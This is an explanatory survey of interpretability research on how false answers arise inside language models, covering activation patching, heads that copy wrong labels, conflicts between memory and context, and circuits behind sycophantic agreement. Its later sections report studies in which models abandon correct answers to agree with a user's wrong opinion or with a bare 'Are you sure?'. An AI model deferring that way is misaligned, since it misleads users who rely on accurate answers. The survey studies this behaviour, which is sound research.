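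The transplant test has to produce the particular falsehood, because disturbing a model's computation can cause all sorts of errors. *ADAG* (2026) presents a way to label parts of a model's computation automatically. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas while the researchers steered groups of internal features one at a time. Steering several of the groups left the probability of "Austin" at 94% or more. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left it at 52.7%, with 22.1% on "Oklahoma" (perhaps the start of "Oklahoma City") and 11.8% on "Atlanta". The group clearly matters to the right answer, but steering it spread probability over different wrong answers, so this is not evidence that the group passes on any particular one.

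A stricter version of the transplant test uses several wrong runs, each with a different city. If the state from a "Melbourne" run makes the model answer "Melbourne", and the state from a "Perth" run makes it answer "Perth", the answer depends on what the state contains. This is close to David Lewis's later account of causation as influence, which Schaffer summarises in *Causation, influence, and effluence* as little changes in the cause mapping onto big changes in the effect. Schaffer argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and that the account lacks a physical connection. Influence would not be enough here either, because changing a cue can also change the answer in an orderly way.

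The Dallas experiment contains such a cue, because the vector copied from "Oakland" seems to change the capital by way of the state's name. A whole-state patch therefore produces the specific answer without necessarily copying it. There are two ways to check for this:

- **Edit one piece of content.** The researcher changes only "Sydney" to "Melbourne" within the copied state. If the answer follows, the model was using the name.
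- **Block further processing.** The researcher copies the state but holds later MLPs to their outputs from the truthful run, much as Meng and colleagues did when they restored the subject's vector. A cue should lose most of its effect, because the model can no longer work out the answer from it. A finished "Sydney" should keep more of its effect, though attention must still be free to move it.

Neither check is perfect, because the edit can miss a second copy in another form, and the blocked MLPs may have been doing other necessary work. The distinction between a falsehood and a cue also depends on what counts as the falsehood. The token in a false encyclopedia entry already contains the word "Sydney", but to represent the claim that Sydney is the capital, the model has to connect the word with Australia and with being a capital, which may happen several layers later.

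### Other ways to arrive at "Sydney"

A model can answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" without carrying the error from layer to layer. It may produce "Sydney" only in the last layers, or produce it separately at several stages. It may represent both answers but give "Sydney" the higher final score. Or it may never retrieve "Canberra" and answer "Sydney" by default.

If the model writes "Sydney" late, a component near the output adds the name, and the states it reads don't contain it. Patching early layers can still change the answer, because the component must compute "Sydney" from earlier information such as "Australia" and "capital", so early effects aren't evidence against late writing. If the name is written late, replacing the component's output with a neutral one should remove "Sydney", while editing "Sydney" in the states it reads should have no effect. If the component were instead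 a head copying the name from an earlier position, changing "Sydney" to "Melbourne" at that position would change the answer to "Melbourne".

Repeated production is easier to mistake for carrying, because the reading test finds "Sydney" at one layer after another. Heads in layers 12, 18 and 25 might each read the name from the same false passage and write it at the last token. This is like the moving spot with a red lens on the spotlight, where every place on the wall is red because of a shared source. Patching can separate the two accounts. If a researcher erases "Sydney" from the last token after layer 12 and it is back by layer 18, the later copy did not depend on the earlier one. Removing the name at the passage should then remove all the copies. (The passage's own position may still carry "Sydney" up through the layers, so the verdict applies only to the last token.)

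But the patch itself can bring the name back by activating a backup head. Mueller compares such heads to a rock that would have broken a bottle if another rock hadn't hit the bottle first, an example he also takes from Hall. So the researcher needs to check whether the head in layer 18 was already writing "Sydney" in the unpatched run. If it was, the model normally produces the name more than once. If it started only after the patch, the model may normally carry the name from layer to layer, and the patch has revealed a backup. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown several fully redundant causes acting at once in a large language model.

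In a contest, the model represents the right answer, but something favours the wrong one more strongly. The best evidence for this would come from removing "Sydney" with a neutral patch. If the model then outputs "Canberra", that information must have been in the model already, because the patch didn't supply it. A logit of 12 for "Canberra" is not enough, because if "Melbourne" and "Perth" also score about 12, the model may only encode that Canberra is an Australian city.

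The model could carry both "Sydney" and "Canberra" to the last layers, so competition between the two names doesn't rule out that the falsehood is carried from layer to layer. The four tests might all succeed for "Sydney" and still leave out half the explanation, because a stronger signal for "Canberra" would have prevented the error.

### When the truth never arrived

The model might instead fail to retrieve "Canberra" and default to "Sydney" because Sydney is a famous Australian city. In that case, a neutral patch that removes "Sydney" should produce "Melbourne" or a vague answer, and a patch that supplies "Canberra" should correct the error.

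The transplant test can be badly misleading here. Copying the last token's state from the wrong run into the truthful run overwrites "Canberra". If "Sydney" is the model's default answer, the model will then give it, even though the copied state need not have contained that name. Copying in a neutral state instead serves as a control. If that also produces "Sydney", the original transplant shows only that the correct answer was lost. In that case, an edit meant to change "Sydney" to "Melbourne" in the copied state should also make no difference.

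Absences are a problem for any theory on which causes transmit something to their effects. A plant dies because nobody watered it, but no physical process runs from the missing water to the dead plant. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, accepts that this is not causation on his theory. He calls it quasi-causation and explains it through a counterfactual. Some real process caused the outcome, and the missing event would have prevented that outcome by interacting with the process. In the Sydney case, the real process is whatever links Australia with Sydney, and retrieving "Canberra" would have prevented it from deciding the answer. So, at least for absences, Dowe's theory relies on counterfactuals, which he and Salmon had built it to avoid.

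Jonathan Schaffer rejects Dowe's distinction and counts absences as genuine causes. One can say that no falsehood travelled through the layers without settling that dispute.

Dowe also warns that causation and prevention can be hard to tell apart in practice. Holding someone under water kills them by preventing oxygen from reaching them, although it looks like a plain case of causing death. Similarly, an attention head that appears to favour "Sydney" may be suppressing "Canberra".

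Some errors may occur because a feature suppresses a mechanism that would have prevented them. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tends to refuse by default and that "known entity" features suppress this tendency. If such a feature responds to a name the model has little other information about, it could remove the refusal that would have stopped a wrong guess. Patching that feature would then make the error appear or disappear, even though the feature contains no part of the false answer.

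## How does a false statement in the prompt reach the answer?

False text in the prompt is the easiest kind of error to trace because researchers know which words are false and can change them. Most experiments either show the model worked examples with wrong answers, which it may imitate, or contradict a fact it can recall.

### Worked examples with wrong labels

A model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested what happens when the examples are wrong. They gave 11 models, including GPT-J, tasks from 14 text classification datasets, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They put up to 40 examples before each question, with labels that were either all correct or all swapped in a consistent way. In a toy dataset, for instance, every vegetable might have the label "sport".

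With 40 wrong examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model also became about twice as likely to output the wrong label that the examples indicated.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. After a certain depth, which they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and the prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than the final one on all but one dataset. They call this overthinking.

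Setting parts of the later layers to zero can help identify which components lower accuracy when the prompt contains wrong examples. Zeroing GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLPs raised it only to 38.0%. The same treatment made no clear difference in the larger GPT-NeoX, so late attention may not be the main cause in every model.

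Halawi and colleagues suspected late heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class as the question and copy their labels. If the question is "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and if those labels are "sport", it raises the logit of "sport". They called these false induction heads, by analogy with induction heads. They picked the five heads in GPT-J whose attention best fitted this pattern on the toy dataset, about 1% of the total, and set them to zero. Averaged over the 14 datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong and correct examples, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. Direct logit attribution on the toy dataset showed that the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with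 about zero for random heads.

The name "false induction head" can be misleading, because the falsehood is in the labels the head copies. To find the label to copy, the head has to correctly match "beet" with the other vegetables. If the examples had been labelled correctly, the same behaviour would have copied "plant/vegetable". The behaviour that Halawi and colleagues used to select these heads does not depend on whether a label is true.

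Removing the five heads still left more than 60% of the gap, perhaps because other components contribute or because setting heads to zero disturbs the model in other ways. Even with all layers after 16 removed, GPT-J reached only 47.7% with wrong examples, compared with 65.5% for the full model with correct ones. Some of that difference may come from the help that correct examples give, which removing heads or layers would not restore.

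### When the wrong answer is not in the prompt

An attention head can copy a false label directly from the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts in which the model has to work out the wrong answer instead. For example, it has to complete "3+3=" after seeing "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". The answer 7 follows the examples but breaks the rules of addition, so whether it is an error depends on the standard. In their tests, the required number never appeared among the earlier answers, so the models could not copy it from them. All six models learned the pattern to some degree, and did better with more examples.

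They used path patching on Gemma-2 9B, copying states from a prompt with correct sums into one with wrong sums. They found three groups of heads and proposed the following account:

1. At each example's answer, such as the 3 in "1+1=3", one group attends to the "=" just before it and registers that the answer differs from the 2 the model was expecting.
2. At the final "=", a second group attends to those earlier answers and writes an adjustment of +1. Ye and colleagues call these function induction heads.
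3. In the last two layers, a third group gathers this and other information into the prediction.

The second step has the best evidence. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs from the prompt with correct sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. This is a strong result on the removal test, although the replacement outputs came from a run that favoured the ordinary sum rather than from a neutral run.

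They also added the heads' outputs to prompts that repeat a number, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". Each head had a different effect. One raised the logit of the next number up, another lowered the logit of the original number, and another favoured all larger digits. The combined effect of nine heads was to add one.

The heads seem to carry over an instruction to add one, which the model combines with the sum to get 7. In terms of the four tests, this instruction is a cue. The false statement "3+3=7" isn't in the prompt and probably isn't in the early layers either. The model produces the error in its late layers, although the false pattern behind it entered at the earliest ones.

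Gemma uses the same heads for other tasks, including a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet and addition in base 8, where 25+16 is 43. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that switching off such heads, or false induction heads, to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. Gemma had little ability in base 8 to lose, since on the two kinds of sum where the answer differs from ordinary addition it was right in only 16% and 14% of cases. Without the six heads it was never right. The warning is still sensible, because users often want a model to follow an unusual rule in a prompt.

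### One bad example among good ones

In the experiments above, all the examples pointed to the same wrong rule. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted a single example and left the others correct. In their main task, the model has to work out from the examples which arithmetic operation to apply, and the correct rule is the one that most of the examples follow. Their four models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, performed at chance without examples, so no remembered fact could compete with the prompt.

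One bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also included seven good examples. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's wrong answer followed the bad example's operation 81% of the time.

Probes detected both rules from the early and middle layers on, but the logit lens showed a clear preference only in the late layers. In one set of readings with the bad example in the prompt, the last layer gave the correct rule a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted rule 0.22. Without the bad example, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.00. The bad example made the correct rule less likely, but on average it was still more likely than the corrupted rule.

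Jiao and colleagues divide the process into two phases. In the first, "vulnerability heads" in the early and middle layers attend heavily to one example's position, and their output changes sharply when that example is corrupted. The researchers think these heads create a conflict between the corrupted example's rule and the rule in most of the examples. In the second phase, "susceptible heads" in the late layers should settle the conflict in favour of the majority rule, but their direct contribution shifts towards the corrupted one.

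The ablation results give this account only modest support. Jiao and colleagues report relative improvements of more than 10%, but they found gains that large in only two of the 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads removed that they tried. In 18 combinations, performance improved by less than 5% or not at all, and Qwen3-4B never gained as much as 2%. Removing random heads made performance worse, so the selected heads probably matter.

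There is also some evidence that the phases are linked. In Qwen3-4B, removing vulnerability heads reduced the shift in the leading susceptible heads more than removing random heads did, so the late heads depend to some extent on the earlier ones. Patching would be needed to test whether the false rule reaches the late heads through the earlier ones.

### A false sentence against a remembered fact

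Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that make a false claim, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for that country's capital. The model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall the correct answer, "Warsaw". They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts.

Using direct logit attribution, they scored all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B on how much each favoured the true city over the false one. From the strongest, they chose a memory head in layer 15, which favoured the true city, and an in-context head in layer 19, which favoured the false one. They then multiplied the contribution of each chosen head by various factors. The most effective change was multiplying the memory head's contribution by −0.7, after which the model gave the false city in 88% of cases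 and the true one in 4%. A negative factor reverses what the head writes, so this did more than remove the head's support for "Warsaw" and probably made the head work against that answer.

Getting the model to give the true answer was much harder. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined this and related studies in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and noted that strengthening the memory head never raised the share of true answers above 20%.

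The outcome also depends on what the model learned in training. Yu and colleagues found that models were more likely to give the true capital when the country appeared often in the training data, and less likely to adopt the false city when that city appeared often. Larger models also relied more on memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and found the same effect of size overall, although it varied between model families. The effect of the country's frequency was clear in 17 of the models and absent in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

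*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) applied the same idea to larger groups of heads. It ranked heads by a gradient-based importance score and called the top 5% for each answer "memory heads" and "context heads". Most were in the middle and late layers, and the two groups brought different answers to the last token. On this account, the conflict arises where those two streams of information meet.

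Copying by attention is the clearest case of content moving intact between positions. An attention head reads the word "London" at its position in the prompt and writes to the last token, raising the logit of "London" there. When the false answer wins, it is the city named in the prompt, so the answer changes with the city. Attribution and scaling don't show that the internal states also carry the particular city. Showing that would require transplanting activations from a prompt that names a different one.

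Even if the copy is exact, it involves only one move from one position in the text to another, and that move may happen several times. Campregher and colleagues list four heads in GPT-2, two in layer 9 and two in layer 10, that favour the false word. If each head copies the word directly from the prompt, the model is producing the error repeatedly, and the layer-10 heads don't depend on the copies from layer 9.

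### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads instead make the true answer more likely. According to Campregher and colleagues, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found such heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B using prompts like "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word raised the share of true answers to about half. When Campregher and colleagues repeated this on GPT-2 with a factor of 10, true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000.

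These heads lower the logit of the word they attend to, so the model becomes less likely to output "Indonesian" when they attend to it more. The earlier studies gave different explanations for this. Ortu and colleagues thought that the heads suppress words the context has wrongly supplied. McDougall and colleagues (2024) had studied one of the GPT-2 heads, in layer 10, and concluded that it suppresses copying in general.

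Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false word in each prompt with the true one. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening them should have had little effect on these prompts. But it made the models less likely to repeat the true word. Strengthening the heads by a factor of 10 reduced the share of true answers to below 70% in both models, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also" instead. The heads seem to suppress repeated words, whether true or false.

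Many of the true answers that seemed to come from memory may also have been copied from the subject's name in the prompt. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the name contained the right answer, as "Toronto Zoo" contains "Toronto". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true word nor the false one. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which seems to rely more on recall.

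The wording of the false statement also affects the answer. GPT-2 gave 412 true answers when the false statement and the question had the same form. It gave 2,186, with no change to its attention heads, when the false statement began with "Consider" and the subject's name, then continued in a new sentence starting with "It". This is consistent with copying that depends partly on a match between the two sentences. If the effect depended on how plausible the claim was, its grammar would probably matter less.

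### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that whether a head favours memory or context can change when the context changes, so adjusting that head does not reliably control which one wins. They gave Gemma-2b false claims about capitals, either as a single sentence or as a coherent paragraph with persuasive evidence for the false answer, and then set individual heads to zero.

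When the prompt contained a single sentence, removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13, so the head had been suppressing that answer. When the prompt contained a paragraph instead, removing the same head lowered the probability by 0.17, so the head had been promoting the false answer. The effect of removing a head in layer 13 also reversed, from +0.11 to −0.13. These were two of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer in the single-sentence prompts. Removing either of the other two still raised it in the paragraph prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that a head's role depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

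In this experiment, heads switched roles when a persuasive paragraph replaced one sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues call this a slight change in the prompt, but it is larger than that, and the experiment doesn't show that heads also switch roles when someone rephrases a question. Their results show that small changes can alter the answer. With the false statement held constant, rephrasing the question changed the rate of true answers by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B. Inserting unrelated text about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of false answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it in many Qwen3 and Ministral models. These tests measured outputs, so they don't show which heads changed.

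Whether a head favours the true or the false answer can also depend on the subject matter. Campregher and colleagues found a head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B that favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. It is therefore safest to use labels such as "memory head" only to describe what a head does on a particular set of prompts.

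### Whether the truth is still there

Removing heads also tests whether the model still has access to the right answer, since the removal doesn't supply it. With the persuasive paragraphs, Li and colleagues measured a probability of 0.03 for the true answer. Removing the head with the largest effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, so the model must have been able to obtain the true capital. This experiment doesn't show whether the model represented the capital all along or retrieved it only once the false answer no longer interfered.

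Removing the top ten heads together gave only 0.14, although removing each one alone helped. Li and colleagues attribute this to interactions, since removing an early head changes the input to later heads. They instead run the model twice, saving the outputs of a few selected heads in the first run and adding scaled versions of them in the second. In most of their tests, this almost completely reversed the preference for the false answer, even with the persuasive paragraphs. The saved outputs came from the same misleading prompt, so the correction didn't require giving the model the right answer.

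Similarly, with the false worked examples, the logit lens gave more accurate labels in GPT-J's middle layers than the final output did. That might only mean that the model hadn't yet learned the swapped labels by those layers. To test this, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in one dataset with "A" and "B", which have no prior connection to film reviews. With wrong examples, the middle-layer labels were then no more accurate than chance, though they had beaten chance with the original words. So the model was probably using what it already knew about the meaning of those words, and late heads then outweighed that knowledge.

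But a model can also repeat a false answer from the prompt because it can't recall the true one. Fouilhé and colleagues tested what each model could recall when the prompt contained no false statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled capitals and official languages at least 85% of the time, so for those facts the false answer does compete with a true one. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled 0% of book authors. If one of these models repeats a false author's name from the prompt, removing that name would not lead it to give the true one.

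## When a user asserts a wrong answer, what is passed on?

A user who writes "I think it's Sydney" puts a wrong answer in the prompt, much as a false encyclopedia entry does, but the sentence is also a true statement of what the user thinks. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the term sycophantic agreement for cases in which a model would have answered correctly but defers to the user's view. A model that didn't know the answer and adopted the user's suggestion would not count, so researchers first have to check what the model answers when the user offers no opinion.

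Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test, and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, although this includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. They agreed more often when the user wrote "I believe" than when the user attributed the same belief to someone else.

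### A late shift in the preferred answer

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, to find out where the answer changes. In the first ten layers, the model favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. The scores with and without the user's opinion diverged around layers 16 to 19, and by layer 19 the user's answer dominated. With the opinion in the prompt, the right answer did not gain a strong lead at any layer. This differs from the false worked examples, where GPT-J's middle layers gave better answers than its last layer.

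Wang and colleagues then patched in both directions at the layer where the lens readings with and without the opinion differed most, which they give as layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. (Elsewhere they put Llama's peak at around layer 23.) Restoring patches reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and damaging patches raised it to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause the sycophancy. But layer 32 is Llama's last layer, and a patch there would change almost any answer, whatever had produced it. Because they patched so much later than layer 19, the logit lens is the only evidence for the turning point there.

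### The label-swapped control

Chen and colleagues studied the same Llama model with three versions of each question. In their example, the right answer is helium, but the user prefers hydrogen.

- **Plain:** helium has the label D and hydrogen has the label B. The model correctly answers D.
- **Misleading:** the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The model answers B.
- **Label-swapped:** there is no opinion, but helium now has the label B and hydrogen has D, while the text of the options stays in place. The model answers B, which is now correct.

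Every prompt ends with the opening of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the model's choice.

The third version is needed because the plain and misleading runs differ both in whether the prompt contains an opinion and in which letter the model answers. A patch between them can pick up components involved in either difference. The plain and label-swapped runs also end in different letters, but neither prompt contains an opinion. A component that matters in both comparisons probably helps to find the answer, while one that matters only in the first probably processes the opinion.

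Chen and colleagues kept only questions that Llama answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options' labels or texts. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the answer on 32.8% of these questions. They then copied the last token's state from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time.

In the label-swapped run, the patches had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large one from layer 17. In the misleading run, the effect began to rise at around layer 12. The state at the last token was already influencing the answer by then, but the logit lens gave each of the four letters a probability of about 25% until layer 16.

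Chen and colleagues call the early step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval. They use "retrieval" to mean that the model writes a candidate answer to the last token in a form that directly favours an output token, which is the form the lens detects. The opinion enters in some other form. The lens readings in the two studies agree quite well, so the late shift that Wang and colleagues found is probably where the opinion's effect becomes readable by the lens, several layers after that effect starts.

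Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found a similar gap when the pressure came from other models. They told Llama that three named models supported the same wrong answer, and it gave in on about 76% of the questions it had answered correctly. Restoring patches had a growing effect between layers 14 and 18, and from layer 18 on they recovered 96% of the correct answer's lost probability. The recovery came from patching attention outputs; patching MLP outputs had no effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast this with the later shift in Wang and colleagues' study. However, the logit-lens readings in *Not Just RLHF* first favoured the wrong answer at layer 17, so much of the contrast may come from comparing a patching result with a logit-lens result.

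The misleading prompt contains a sentence that the label-swapped control lacks, so some of the early effect could come from the presence of any opinion, whether right or wrong. A prompt in which the user names the right answer would help rule this out.

### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues next patched the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token. From layer 17 on, heads that mattered in the misleading run also tended to matter in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two effects. The researchers call the strongest of these answer retrieval heads. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, the opinion heads, had a strong effect in the misleading run alone. The low correlation adds little to the layer-by-layer result, because early patches barely affected the label-swapped run, leaving little effect there to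 correlate with.

In the misleading run, a probe could decode the user's preferred letter from the opinion heads' outputs, but decoded the correct letter poorly. In the plain run, neither letter was strongly present in those outputs. The retrieval heads' outputs contained the correct letter in the plain run and the user's letter in the misleading one. So the same late heads seem to retrieve the answer in both runs, and the user's opinion changes which answer they retrieve.

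A few opinion heads account for most of the effect in Llama. Restoring the four strongest to their states from the plain run reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers selected questions on which the opinion had swayed the model. Setting a single opinion head to zero raised accuracy on the misleading prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6. Zeroing a small group of heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss in performance.

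Unlike a restoring patch, zeroing an opinion head doesn't supply the right answer, so a model that then answers "helium" must have got it from the question and its own knowledge. But while the opinion is in place, the lens readings never show a strong preference for the right answer. This suggests that the model often answers wrongly because the retrieval heads fetch something else, rather than because a stronger signal overrides the right answer in the last layers.

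The same separation between early and late heads appears in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with retrieval starting after layer 17 in Mistral and layer 27 in Gemma. But the opinion signal is spread over more heads than in Llama, so Llama's small group of heads is not typical even of models of similar size. Restoring the ten strongest heads left 18.6% of answers sycophantic in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, and zeroing any single head raised accuracy on misleading prompts by at most 18 points.

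Training that rewards a model for pleasing users seems to strengthen these heads rather than create them. Chen and colleagues compared Llama with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both, but their average effect rose from 0.051 of the gap in the base model to 0.116 after the further training. The retrieval heads hardly changed. For this comparison, the prompt stated "The answer is (B)" without attributing it to anyone, which suggests that opinion heads may respond to any stated answer, whoever gives it.

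Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that in 10 of 12 comparisons, base models gave in to pressure at least as often as versions trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with the stronger opinion heads in the trained Llama, because further training can strengthen both those heads and other parts of the model that counteract them.

### A reference to the answer, or the answer itself?

Chen and colleagues propose that an opinion head mainly carries a reference, which identifies the user's choice without containing the answer. Later heads then use the reference to retrieve the answer from elsewhere in the prompt. A probe can identify the user's preferred answer from the opinion head's output, but this doesn't show that the head carries the answer, since a reference also identifies the user's choice.

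The probe can't distinguish between these accounts. If a head's output encoded something like "the second option", the probe would learn in training to associate that pattern with the letter B. It could then predict B from the output even though the output didn't contain the letter itself.

The same heads mattered when the user described the answer without using its letter or any of its words, for instance by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user gave the letter. The overlap was also eight of ten on trivia questions with no options, and in conversations where the user objected to a correct first answer and proposed another. In Llama, none of the ten met the criteria for induction heads, the standard kind that copies repeated text. So the opinion heads do more than copy a word or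 letter. But earlier layers could have worked out "hydrogen" from the description, and the heads might still carry that answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by patching between unrelated trivia questions. As an invented example, suppose one user suggests Sydney as the capital of Australia, and another suggests Monet as the painter of a Van Gogh. The researchers would copy one head's output from the first run into the second and measure how much more probable "Sydney" becomes. If the head carries the name itself, "Sydney" should become somewhat more probable even in a question about painting. If the head carries a reference to something in the first prompt, the patch should have little effect on that probability.

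Copying a retrieval head's output substantially raised the probability of the first user's answer, while copying an opinion head's output had only about one-fifth the effect. This doesn't seem to be just because opinion heads are weaker overall. In the comparison with the base model, the ten strongest heads of each kind closed about 12% of the gap on average, although the two groups were measured against different runs. The cross-question results in Mistral and Gemma followed the same pattern.

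This is good evidence that opinion heads depend on their original prompt, but they could still carry the answer. Later heads might take "Sydney" from an opinion head and use it to search for matching text in the prompt. A question about painting would contain no match, so the answer would have little effect even if the head carried it. One-fifth is also more than zero, so some of the answer may travel in a form that later layers can use in any prompt.

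A more precise test would keep the same four options and change their order. In the first prompt, the user prefers (B) hydrogen. In the second, hydrogen is option C and oxygen is option B. The researcher copies the opinion heads' outputs from the first run into the second. If the model answers C, the heads carried something specific to hydrogen. If it answers B, they carried either the letter or the position in the list. Swapping only the labels could distinguish between the two.

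Other evidence points to a signal that directs later heads to the answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a persuasive passage for a wrong option before the list of choices and applied restoring patches to single components. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the recovery. In Llama-3, the strongest was in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. Sun and colleagues found that this head copies whichever option it attends to, and that persuasion works mainly by changing which option that is. A single direction in the vectors of the option tokens largely controls where the head attends. Earlier heads that read keywords in the passage write the signal along that direction.

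Here the signal is at the options, whereas Chen and colleagues found theirs at the last token. Both findings could be right, because a head's attention depends on the vector at its own position and on the vectors at the positions it can read. In either case, the signal determines which option the later head reads, and the head gets the answer's letter from that option.

If the reference account is right, the model first represents something true, that the user prefers hydrogen. The error arises when the retrieval heads use that preference to answer a chemistry question. By the four tests, the opinion heads pass on a cue, and the false answer first appears at the last token, around layer 17. It would therefore be misleading to say that layers 12 to 16 carry "hydrogen is the answer", even though a patch there can prevent the model from giving that answer.

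### When the user only asks "Are you sure?"

A user can also make a model change its answer without suggesting another one. Chen and colleagues let Llama answer correctly, then had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of questions, slightly more often than when the user stated an opinion. After the same reply, Mistral changed its answer on 10.7% of questions and Gemma on 0.8%.

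Mostly different heads were involved when the user proposed a specific answer. Only four of the ten strongest early heads also ranked among the ten strongest in this case, and the correlation between the two sets of effects fell to 0.27. Some heads promoted the change only after general doubt. Several of these encoded the original correct answer at that point, so Chen and colleagues think they suppress it and the model then chooses another. Patching shows that these heads contribute to the change, and the probes show that some contain the correct answer, but the claim that they lower that answer's score is an inference. Measuring their effects on each option's logit would test it more directly.

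Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that heads linked to sycophancy focus on the later part of a conversation, including the user's disagreement. When they steered these heads, the model reversed its answer less often. We can't tell from this result whether the heads passed on a preference for another answer or weakened the first one. When the user expresses only general doubt, weakening seems more likely, and the model could then give a wrong answer that no early layer had represented as the user's choice.

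These experiments measure the model's preference at a single answer token. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and agreement with the user can develop there. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four such models by restarting their reasoning from different sentences and counting how often they reached the right answer. In one example, the user suggested a wrong answer about plate boundaries after mentioning that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model favoured the correct answer until its fifth sentence, which cited the tsunami as a reason to prefer the user's suggestion. Duszenko concludes that the prompt alone does not determine whether a model will agree. Patching the state just before the reasoning starts could therefore miss much of how the error develops.

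### The claim that sycophancy and lying share heads

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues instead that a small set of heads registers that the user is wrong, and that the model agrees despite this signal. Pandey ranked heads by how much their outputs differ when the user suggests a wrong answer rather than the right one, and separately by how differently they respond to true and false statements. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", although the model is only judging whether a statement is true.

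Those rankings measure how much a head's output differs, but that difference may not affect the answer. Pandey therefore also patched individual heads in three smaller models and compared the 15 strongest for each task. Ten were the same in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only three in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is still more than the roughly 0.2 expected by chance, but it is weak support for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the strongest evidence of separate opinion heads.

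Chen and colleagues object that heads found by comparing wrong opinions with right ones probably track truthfulness rather than opinion. The user states an opinion in both kinds of prompt, so a head that detects opinions, true or false, may respond about equally to both. Pandey's main ranking also averages each head's output over many questions before taking the difference, which tends to cancel out the particular answers users suggest and leave what wrong suggestions have in common. The method is therefore well suited to finding a signal that something is false, but not to finding which answer a user prefers.

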